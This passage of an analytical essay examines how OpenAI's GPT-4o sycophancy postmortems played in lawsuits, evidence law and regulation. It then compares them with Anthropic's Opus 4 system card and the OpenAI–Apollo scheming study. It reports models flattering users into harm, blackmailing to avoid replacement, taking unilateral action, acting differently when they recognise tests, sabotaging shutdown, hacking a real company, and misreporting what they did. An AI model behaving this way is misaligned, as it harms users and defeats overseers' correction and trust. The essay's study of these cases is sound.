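There is no clear sign that OpenAI lost users or revenue because of the episode, but a loss could easily be missed in the public figures. OpenAI gave a figure of 500 million weekly users in the first postmortem, but does not seem to have published a comparable one, or any revenue figure, for the weeks immediately afterwards. By October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, an increase of 60%.

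That growth rules out a lasting mass departure, but little else. If it was steady, it was about 9% a month, or roughly 1.5 million additional users a day at the start. If two million people had quit over the episode at the beginning of May, new users would have replaced them in less than two days. The total also can't be used to work out how fast ChatGPT would have grown without the episode.

Even a visible fall in usage would have been hard to interpret. Trial users had liked the flattering model, so some people might have used ChatGPT less because OpenAI took it away. Others might have left because of the flattery, or because they had read that OpenAI overruled its testers. The daily number of cancellations by paying subscribers would be better evidence, especially if it rose after 2 May. But the release, the rollback and both postmortems fell within nine days, and a subscriber may not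 cancel until the next monthly payment is due.

Business customers may have reacted more slowly. VentureBeat advised companies to write audits and behavioural testing into their contracts. It suggested that many might move to open models they could run themselves, but named no company that had done so. Lambert had switched to Claude the previous summer, partly because of its personality, but wrote on 4 May that OpenAI's recent work on personality had helped bring him back to ChatGPT.

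## Did the admission count against OpenAI with regulators and in court?

In July 2025 four former US government technologists searched the two postmortems for evidence against OpenAI. Erie Meyer had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Stephanie Nguyen at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Laura Edelson and Jonathan Mayer at the Department of Justice. They wrote their Georgetown Law brief partly for "enforcers", the officials who decide whether to investigate a company.

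The four technologists compared OpenAI's promises with its admissions under the heading "OpenAI proceeded with deployment despite recognized issues". OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic and had promised "rigorous measurement" of safety. It then admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that expert testers had thought the model "felt slightly off". The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and broken public promises are common evidence in such cases. But the technologists did not accuse OpenAI of breaking any law.

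Their evidence is weaker than their heading suggests. They cite remarks by Aidan McLaughlin and Joanne Jang, but both were explaining the fault after the release, so the remarks can't show what OpenAI knew beforehand. The missing test suggests that OpenAI failed to look for the problem, not that it recognised it. The remaining evidence is the testers' unease and OpenAI's statement that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The statement is probably more damaging because it is specifically about sycophancy, though OpenAI did not say when those discussions began or what anyone concluded.

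The brief ends with questions much like those in an investigator's request for documents: who authorised the release, what score a model needed to pass, which internal reports had described sycophantic behaviour, and what OpenAI did about them. The last question is how OpenAI told people that they had received answers it later described as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI had published that description on its website, but did not say in either postmortem that it had contacted anyone who had used the withdrawn model. Someone who stopped taking a medicine with ChatGPT's encouragement that week might never have learned that OpenAI considered the model faulty.

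### What the lawsuits take from the postmortems

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They make seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), including defective design of GPT-4o, failure to warn users of its dangers, and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

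The Raines' lawyers quote the first postmortem in one sentence of a complaint with almost 190 numbered paragraphs. They use it to support their claim that OpenAI built GPT-4o to flatter people and keep them talking. They write that OpenAI "itself admitted" that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

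OpenAI wrote those words about the April update, which it released two weeks after Adam died, so he never used that model. OpenAI also admitted only a mistake in training, not the deliberate design that the Raines allege. OpenAI may have trained earlier versions of GPT-4o in a similar way, but the quoted words do not show that.

Two other statements would help the Raines more because they concern the period before Adam's death. In his post of 27 April, Altman blamed more than one update, presumably including the one released on 27 March, while Adam was still using ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in March the company's leaders had received puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Kwon said the emails "got it on our radar".

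The Raines' lawyers also left OpenAI's most useful admission out of their argument about safety testing: a year after first launching GPT-4o in May 2024, it still had no launch test for sycophancy. The argument relies instead on reports that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week before that launch. The lawyers probably left the admission out because their case is about how ChatGPT responded to a suicidal teenager, and flattery is only part of that.

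A newer admission mattered more than the April postmortem, because it fit Adam's case far better. In August, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post conceding that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and Adam had had that kind of long conversation. When the lawyers amended *Raine v. OpenAI* that autumn, they kept the quotation from the postmortem but gave the new post its own section, arguing that OpenAI had known about this flaw and hidden it. Later in the complaint, they call OpenAI's emphasis on long conversations "a distraction" from its decision to drop an earlier rule against engaging with users about self-harm.

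Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025, also before the April update. In *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), his lawyers link his decline to earlier updates, in November 2024 and January 2025. They too quote OpenAI's phrase "overly supportive but disingenuous", but they do say that OpenAI made this admission "later".

Jacob Irwin's case comes closest to the April update. Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, had used ChatGPT mainly for work until April 2025, when he began discussing physics with it. According to *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. He sent it 1,460 messages over two days in late May and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August.

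Irwin's lawyers quote OpenAI's statement that the update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". They date this admission to April, though it comes from the second postmortem, published on 2 May. They argue that the rollback "did not reverse what was happening to Jacob", who by then trusted ChatGPT completely and called it his "AI brother". The April model may have contributed to that trust. But his worst days came about three weeks after the rollback, when he was presumably using the restored version, so even this suit is mostly about GPT-4o in general.

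Irwin's lawyers also attached an admission from ChatGPT itself. After his mother gained access to his conversations, she asked it what had gone wrong, and it listed failures such as "over-accommodation of unreality". This is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew or did, because a language model asked to explain its failures will usually come up with some, and a sycophantic one is especially likely to agree with an upset parent.

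Other suits depend even less on the April episode. In *Doe v. OpenAI* (2026), a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity it classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons", but according to Doe, a member of the safety team reviewed the account and restored it. She says she reported him to OpenAI that November and that it did nothing. Her lawyers' summary of the case doesn't mention the April update or the postmortems. They have little need of either, because they accuse OpenAI of ignoring warnings about one man.

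### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

OpenAI answered the Raines in court on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product, according to TechSpot, and argued that he had broken terms of service that forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

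The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Carrier Management (2025), an insurance news site, quotes his complaint that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI (2025) said in a public statement that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

These defences do not depend on whether GPT-4o was sycophantic. Jurors could believe everything in the postmortems and still find for OpenAI if they decided that something other than ChatGPT caused Adam's death. This is another reason to doubt that the April admission will matter much in his case.

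In February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. They involve ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed someone else. Consolidation lets one judge handle questions the cases share, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over, but each plaintiff still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm in their own case.

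People have kept suing OpenAI since then. Doe filed her complaint in April, and Lines filed his in June. Kristie Carrier also sued in June, bringing a wrongful-death claim over Alice Carrier in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026). *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) followed in July. By early October, no jury seems to have decided any of the GPT-4o suits, and no court seems to have ruled on whether jurors may see the postmortems.

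The postmortems have been useful to the plaintiffs' side outside court. A profile by the legal publication Lawdragon (2026), which appears on the website of the Raines' law firm, begins with the rollback and notes that OpenAI explained it less than three weeks after Adam's death. A reader could easily conclude that Adam had been using the withdrawn update.

### Which parts could a jury hear?

Lawyers can quote almost anything in a complaint, but the rules of evidence determine what a jury hears. All the suits described here are in California state courts, whose evidence rules resemble the federal ones but differ in ways that matter to OpenAI.

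The first obstacle to using the postmortems as evidence against OpenAI is the rule against hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. That reason does not apply when a company's own statement is used against it, so Section 1220 of the California Evidence Code and Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally allow opponents to use such statements. OpenAI published the postmortems on its own website and in its own name, so they almost certainly qualify.

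Remarks by individual employees are harder to use. The federal rule covers what employees say about their work while employed there, but California generally requires the company to have authorised them to speak for it. McLaughlin's post about the system message would therefore be easier to use in federal court than in California state court. Altman's posts would probably qualify in both, since he runs OpenAI and is a defendant.

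Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If she had already left the company when she said this, her remark would not count as OpenAI's own statement, and the plaintiffs would have to call her as a witness.

The second obstacle is a rule that limits the use of later repairs as evidence. If a customer slips on a shop's steps and the owner adds a handrail the next day, the customer generally can't use the handrail to prove that the owner was negligent. Without this rule, owners might leave dangerous steps unrepaired to avoid creating evidence against themselves. The handrail also proves little, because a careful owner might add one after an accident that was nobody's fault. California's Section 1151 and federal Rule 407 both apply this reasoning to measures that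 would have made the earlier harm less likely.

The two rules treat defective products differently. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to such claims. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would fix a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it dangerous would lead to many more lawsuits. The federal rule has explicitly barred later repairs as proof of a product defect since 1997.

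Here is how the rules would probably apply to three statements in the second postmortem:

| What OpenAI wrote | Kind of statement | As proof of negligence | As proof of a defective design |
|---|---|---|---|
| It "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy" | Admission about the past | Allowed | Allowed, though it describes OpenAI's testing more than the product |
| Launching the update was "the wrong call" | Judgement on its own decision | Allowed, though OpenAI could call it hindsight | Allowed, but of limited relevance |
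| It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process | Remedy | Barred | Allowed in California, barred in federal court |

The Raines and Lines claim both negligence and strict liability, so a California jury might hear about the new tests as evidence for strict liability only. The judge would have to tell jurors to ignore the tests when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, which would be hard for them to do. Plaintiffs may also use a later fix for other purposes. For example, if OpenAI argued that it could not have tested for sycophancy, they could point out that it soon did.

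Calling the decision "the wrong call" isn't quite an admission of negligence, because a decision that was reasonable at the time can still turn out badly. OpenAI could argue that it had good test scores and positive reactions from trial users. The plaintiffs would reply that OpenAI's own testers had also warned it, as the same postmortem discloses.

Courts have also disagreed about whether an investigation counts as part of the repair. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the federal appeals court that covers California treated a police department's internal investigation as a remedial measure and kept it from the jury. Three years later, in a case about an air crash in Bali, the same court said the protection covers actual repairs but not the first steps toward deciding whether any are needed. Under the later view, OpenAI's account of what went wrong could be used as evidence. Neither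 decision binds a California state court.

The rules also protect only steps taken after the harm. Adam Raine died and Lines attempted suicide before OpenAI promised anything. Irwin first went to hospital on 26 May, more than three weeks after the second postmortem, so OpenAI would find it harder to keep its promises out of his case.

In Irwin's case, the postmortem is also evidence of what OpenAI knew. On 2 May the company wrote that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns", including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Irwin kept using ChatGPT for weeks afterwards, and his lawyers say OpenAI gave consumers no warning. But in the passage where they quote the second postmortem, they use only the milder words "noticeably more sycophantic".

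OpenAI has some protection against selective quotation. When one side uses part of a document, section 356 of California's Evidence Code lets the other side introduce the rest of the document on the same subject. OpenAI could show the Raines' jury that "overly supportive but disingenuous" described the April update. It could also ask the judge to exclude the quotation by arguing that evidence about a model Adam never used would mislead jurors more than it helped them.

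It would be harder for OpenAI to use the postmortems in its own favour. The hearsay exception works only against the party that made the statement, so the company could not simply offer its posts as proof that it had acted responsibly. It would normally have to call employees to testify about what they did, and the plaintiffs could then question them. (Whether jurors punish or reward a company for such candour is a matter for mock-jury studies, which a later section covers.)

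The plaintiffs could have obtained most of this even if OpenAI had stayed silent. In a lawsuit they can question employees under oath and demand internal documents, including test results and messages from the Slack channel where staff reportedly discussed sycophancy. The postmortems mainly help them know what to ask for.

### What prompted officials to act?

Officials began to put pressure on OpenAI in September 2025, four months after the postmortems but within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the safety of its products. The letter was clearly prompted by the deaths it cited, a young Californian's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long use of ChatGPT. It carried unusual weight because OpenAI was trying to change its corporate structure and needed both attorneys general not to object.

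Six days later the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children and teenagers. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions about testing resemble those in the Georgetown brief, and OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy would be relevant to its answers. But Meta, Snap and xAI also received orders, and they had published nothing like OpenAI's postmortems, so the admission probably didn't draw the agency's attention.

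The clearest official response to sycophancy came in December 2025, when dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", citing suicides and other violence linked to chatbots. Their demands included notifying users who had received potentially harmful answers of this kind. The Georgetown brief had raised a similar question about OpenAI in July. The postmortems may have had some influence, since they had helped make "sycophancy" a familiar word outside AI research, but the attorneys general made the same demands of companies that had admitted nothing.

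Florida's attorney general went further and sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint's first numbered paragraph reads only "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The state thus opened its case by disputing what OpenAI tells parents, and OpenAI had admitted nothing on that subject in either postmortem.

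## Are warnings published before release punished more than admissions after a failure?

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy after users had found it, but developers sometimes publish warnings about misbehaviour they have seen only in their own tests. If these warnings hurt developers more than explaining a failure afterwards, developers have a reason to test less, or at least to say less about what they find.

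A company could be punished for a disclosure through hostile press coverage, lost users, legal action that relies on the disclosure, or a label that sticks to it for years. All four are hard to measure, because an alarming headline may do no harm and a company that loses customers over a disclosure is unlikely to announce it.

Comparing OpenAI's postmortems with another developer's warning would not settle much, because any difference might come from how people already felt about the two companies. A fairer comparison sets each company's warning against its own admission:

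| | Failure that reached users | Misbehaviour seen only in tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sycophancy postmortems, April and May 2025 | Report with Apollo Research on covert behaviour, September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Postmortem on degraded Claude answers, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025 |

If warnings are punished more than admissions, the right-hand case in each row should have harmed the developer more. Neither right-hand case is strictly a warning before release, because Anthropic published its system card together with the model and OpenAI's report covered models already in use. But in both cases the developer had found the behaviour in artificial tests, not through users' complaints.

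### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one set of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different.

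Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% rate therefore applies to one extreme situation, so it is consistent with Anthropic's description of such actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". If one conversation in ten million met all the scenario's conditions, a rate of 84% would mean about eight blackmail attempts in 100 million conversations.

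Anthropic also reported that if a user seemed to be committing a serious wrong, Opus 4 would frequently lock them out of systems or send mass emails to journalists and the police when it had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". Earlier models did this too, though less readily. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions.

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, summarised this finding on X in a post that did not mention the unusual instructions. VentureBeat collected the replies. The entrepreneur Austin Allred asked Anthropic's team "HAVE YOU LOST YOUR MINDS?", and Ben Hyak, co-founder of a company that monitors AI products, wrote "i will never give this model access to my computer". Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context and the behaviour appeared only in tests. VentureBeat corrected its article, which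 had first called the behaviour a "feature". VentureBeat also suggested that the affair might be turning users away from Anthropic, but gave no figures.

Elsewhere the headlines were mostly about blackmail, as in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, also mentioned that early versions of Opus 4 had complied with dangerous requests when the system prompt told them to. Anthropic placed many of its most concerning findings in this group, including early versions that readily planned terrorist attacks. It considered the problem largely fixed after several rounds of changes, which included restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Testing had caught a serious fault before release, but it made a less colourful story than the blackmail.

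People who read system cards for their work were friendlier. In *System Card*, Willison (2025) enjoyed the "particularly spicy notes" and said that Anthropic's system cards were always worth a look. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported that people in her network called the results "scary" and "crazy", but said that she would call the company transparent. She criticised "fear-mongering headlines" for making people wonder whether every chatbot was plotting against them.

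Anthropic then ran a similar experiment on leading models from several developers. Nolan (2025) covered the results in June in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Other developers' models also resorted to blackmail, but by then Claude had already been in the news for it.

### The charge of fear-mongering

A few months later, in October 2025, White House AI czar David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and complaining about state AI laws, so the system card was at most part of the background.

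In 2026 he attacked the later blackmail study, which covered several models, rather than the system card. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes his claim that the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". He argued that the model was following instructions in a setting where blackmail was "the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour outside a test.

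Sacks was right that such scenarios are contrived, as Anthropic had acknowledged about its own version in the system card. But trying many prompts is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, and a fault that takes many attempts to find is still real, even if hardly any user would come across it. In the system card's version, at least, the instructions told the model to think about its goals and did not mention blackmail. The lack of real cases is decent evidence that the behaviour is rare in ordinary use, which Anthropic had claimed from the start.

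Suspicion of this kind of test continued into the summer of 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Claude raised the alarm about a safety problem and kept doing so after a fictional version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told it to stop. The Bureau noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, and said this raises questions about the company's incentives and what the findings can prove. The lead researcher said the results still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

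In August Amodei responded to the wider complaint that Anthropic's warnings were marketing. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he blamed "a crisis of trust" and said a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not end it. He thought critics should complain that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

Publishing contrived tests exposed Anthropic to two incompatible complaints. In May 2025, some developers took the tests too literally and thought Anthropic had built an informer, while Sacks thought the tests showed almost nothing.

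### Anthropic's admission about degraded answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced a decline in Claude's answers for some users in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run the model. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made a model pass over the most probable next word.

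About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The overall error rate could still be low, because each person sends many messages. But once a user's request had reached a wrong server, their next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had many more errors than the average suggests.

Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. OpenAI's tests had also missed its problem in April, but its trial users had liked the faulty model. Anthropic's users had been complaining since early August, and the company did not open an investigation until late that month.

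Most of the anger over Claude's degraded quality came before Anthropic explained the problem. On 8 September Anthropic published a short notice about it, and the next day a developer responded in a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), complaining that Claude Code "fell off a cliff" and that users had known this for weeks. On 12 September, while the incident was still open, Anthropic promised a technical postmortem in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It published the postmortem five days later.

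Reaction to Anthropic's postmortem was calm. It gave dates for each bug and fix, and error rates for the misrouted requests, so it was closer to a proper outage report than OpenAI's had been. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* stressed that the company had taken too long to notice the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that people were discussing how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, was "really glad" of the detail, though he thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". The bugs had caused that damage, and there is little sign that anyone thought worse of Anthropic for explaining them.

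### OpenAI's report on covert behaviour

On 17 September 2025, the day Anthropic published that postmortem, OpenAI reported on a study it had done with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines "scheming" as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because a secret agenda is hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

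OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

This roughly thirtyfold improvement may overstate what the training achieved, because the models often recognised that they were being tested. A model schemed more when the researchers removed that recognition from its written reasoning, and less when they inserted it. When OpenAI tried the method on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use and might provoke deception, the rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI's partner, Apollo Research, likewise wrote in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the training could reduce these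 behaviours but not eliminate them.

Some headlines about the same OpenAI study gave very different impressions of it. Datamation published *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* (2025), while eWeek published *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. TechCrunch called the research "wild" in its headline but wrote that "the news here is actually good news", according to Villpress' repost, *OpenAI’s research on AI models deliberately lying is wild*. The article quotes OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who pointed out that the work took place in simulated environments. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* focused on the possibility that the models had merely learned to behave well in tests.

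OpenAI does not seem to have faced a similar charge of fear-mongering over this report. It had presented the problem with a partial remedy and shown that rivals' models had the same problem. "Covert actions" are also hard to picture, whereas Anthropic's scenario involved an engineer, an affair and a threat.

### Which disclosures cost more?

The table sets out the visible consequences of each case. "None apparent" means only that nothing prominent seems to have happened.

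| Case | Press | Users | Legal action | Lasting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sycophancy | Harsh on the model, then milder criticism of the testing | Loud complaints, no visible loss | Lawsuits quote the postmortems | GPT-4o still known for flattery |
| OpenAI, covert behaviour | Mixed | No visible reaction | None apparent | None apparent |
| Anthropic, degraded answers | Calm, with criticism of the delay | Anger, mostly before the postmortem | None apparent | Some damage to its name for reliability |
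| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Alarmed | Some developers swore off the model, but no figures | None apparent | "Fear-mongering", though mainly over regulation |

The warning probably hurt Anthropic more than the admission did, mainly because of the label. But the failure that reached users hurt OpenAI far more than the warning did, so the simple version of the hypothesis fails for OpenAI.

OpenAI was punished mostly for the model's sycophantic behaviour. Users were furious before the first postmortem, and the lawsuits are mostly about what GPT-4o said to people. If OpenAI had published nothing, it would still have faced most of this anger and litigation. Anthropic's trouble over the blackmail test, by contrast, came almost entirely from publishing it.

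### When silence pays

Suppose a company is deciding whether to disclose a fault, and disclosure would cause it a loss of D. If it stays silent, the fault will come out anyway with probability p and cause a loss of L, so the expected loss from silence is pL. The company is better off staying silent when pL is less than D.

This example uses L = 10 and D = 6, in arbitrary units. Users will almost certainly notice a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, so p might be 0.95. The expected loss from silence is then 9.5, which is 3.5 more than the loss from disclosure. For a fault that appears only in a contrived test, p might be 0.2. The expected loss from silence is then only 2, which is 4 less than the loss from disclosure.

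In this example, the public reacts equally badly to the admission and the warning, since D is 6 in both cases. The company still has a reason to admit the visible fault and hide the other one, so a warning can be worse for the company than silence even if it isn't punished more than an admission. With p at 0.2, D for the warning would have to be less than 2, a third of its value for the admission, for warning to be better for the company than silence.

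There are several ways to change the company's choice:

| Situation | p | L | D | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users will notice the fault | 0.95 | 10 | 6 | 9.5 | Disclose |
| Only the company's tests reveal it | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Outsiders run similar tests | 0.7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Disclose |
| Hiding a known fault brings a heavy penalty | 0.2 | 40 | 6 | 8 | Disclose |
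| People receive warnings calmly | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | Disclose |

Other organizations already test developers' models. Goldman notes that soon after OpenAI opened a web page on its safety tests in May 2025, Palisade Research announced that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic's June study also included other companies' models. If a developer withholds a test result, someone else may therefore publish it.

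The calculation applies to individual facts as well as whole faults. By the time OpenAI published its first postmortem, p was practically 1 for the flattery. The second postmortem disclosed facts that outsiders might never have learned, such as the lack of a launch test for flattery and the testers' unease. The criticism that followed was modest, which suggests that D was fairly small.

A company may also gain from disclosure, which the formula doesn't include. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, told Goldman that the company published its safety standards to put "pressure on all the labs". A reputation for honesty might also attract customers. In the second row of the table, a gain of more than 4 would make the warning worthwhile. But critics can more easily call a warning marketing when the company has more to gain from it.

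### Has criticism made developers more secretive?

Goldman thought the backlash against Anthropic would probably make other companies less forthcoming. She pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. These examples show that companies were already inconsistent about disclosure, but they date from March and April 2025, so the backlash in May can't have caused them.

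Later events give her fear little support. Anthropic published its study of several companies' models a month later, and OpenAI published the Apollo study in September. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, more than twice as long as the one that caused the trouble.

Still, a list of publications leaves out the results that companies kept to themselves. A company can also avoid deciding whether to disclose a result by not running the test. In April 2025 OpenAI had no sycophancy score for its update. If outsiders punish companies for the results of voluntary tests, companies have more reason not to run them.

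### Harder cases from 2026

The Fable 5 system card caused its own backlash. According to Fortune (2026), researchers and other users were angry about a safeguard that worked silently and that Anthropic had described deep inside the document. Anthropic responded by becoming more open about it. This disclosure also came with the release, but it concerned something that would happen to real users, and they complained that Anthropic hadn't made it prominent enough.

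In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. The incident doesn't fit either column of the original comparison, because the main model involved was internal and the misbehaviour happened in a test, but the victim was a real company. Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

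In August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published another. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found OpenAI's report corporate and short on reflection. He complained that, unlike the outside report, it quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. He also learned from it that staff had noticed earlier warning signs but had not escalated them. As with sycophancy, OpenAI's account gave critics more to criticise, but this time they could also compare it with an independent one.

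OpenAI's decision to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a pure warning, because the public never received the model. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report from late September, which was based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

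Pearl was not alarmed and concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra was "a faulty product, so OpenAI, to its credit, didn't ship it". Withholding the model may have made OpenAI's warning more believable, since a company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. But this is one journalist's reaction within hours of the news, and it is much too early to look for lawsuits or a lasting label.

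In its second postmortem on the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to formally consider behaviour problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public sign so far that such a problem can stop one. It is a less demanding test than the April update, though, because it is unclear whether trial users liked GPT-6.1 Astra or whether the evidence against it consisted only of testers' impressions.

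### How much can so few cases prove?

The cases in the original comparison differ in several other ways that could explain the results. One is real harm. The April GPT-4o update encouraged dangerous decisions and Anthropic's bugs spoiled people's code, but the behaviour in the two test reports took place in simulations. People had good reason to be angrier about GPT-4o than about the simulated covert actions.

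The cases also differ in how much choice the companies had. Both failures that reached users had drawn complaints before the admissions, while both companies published their test results voluntarily. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of speaking after a failure from the effect of speaking under pressure. Separating them would require a case in which a company admitted a fault its users had not noticed. OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of o4-mini in June 2025, after its own monitoring detected a problem, comes close, but that fault was much smaller.

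Anthropic's reputation probably mattered as well. The company had made safety central to its public image, and it was already in a political argument about regulation when Sacks accused it of fear-mongering. Its opponents might have said the same if it had never published the blackmail test. Timing mattered too, because blackmail by an AI model was new in May 2025. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, agents had broken into a real company's systems, and a model that failed to ask permission seemed mild by comparison.

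The choice of cases is also biased. The Opus 4 system card is famous because of the reaction to one part of it. Anthropic also reported in the card that several sycophancy tests had found no serious problem in Opus 4. It published the card less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted to having no launch test for sycophancy. A fair sample of warnings would include the many system card findings that nobody outside the field discusses, and it would make the average penalty look much smaller.

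The two companies' results conflict, and even if both had supported the hypothesis, the evidence would have been weak. If each result were equally likely to go either way, both would support the hypothesis by chance a quarter of the time. Five companies would all have to support it before chance became an unlikely explanation, at 1 in 32.

The Opus 4 system card shows that a voluntary warning can bring a company hostility it would have avoided by keeping quiet, but one case can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would take a large sample of disclosures, including dull ones, and people to grade the reactions without knowing which company made each disclosure.

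## What do studies of other industries show about the cost of admitting failures and risks?

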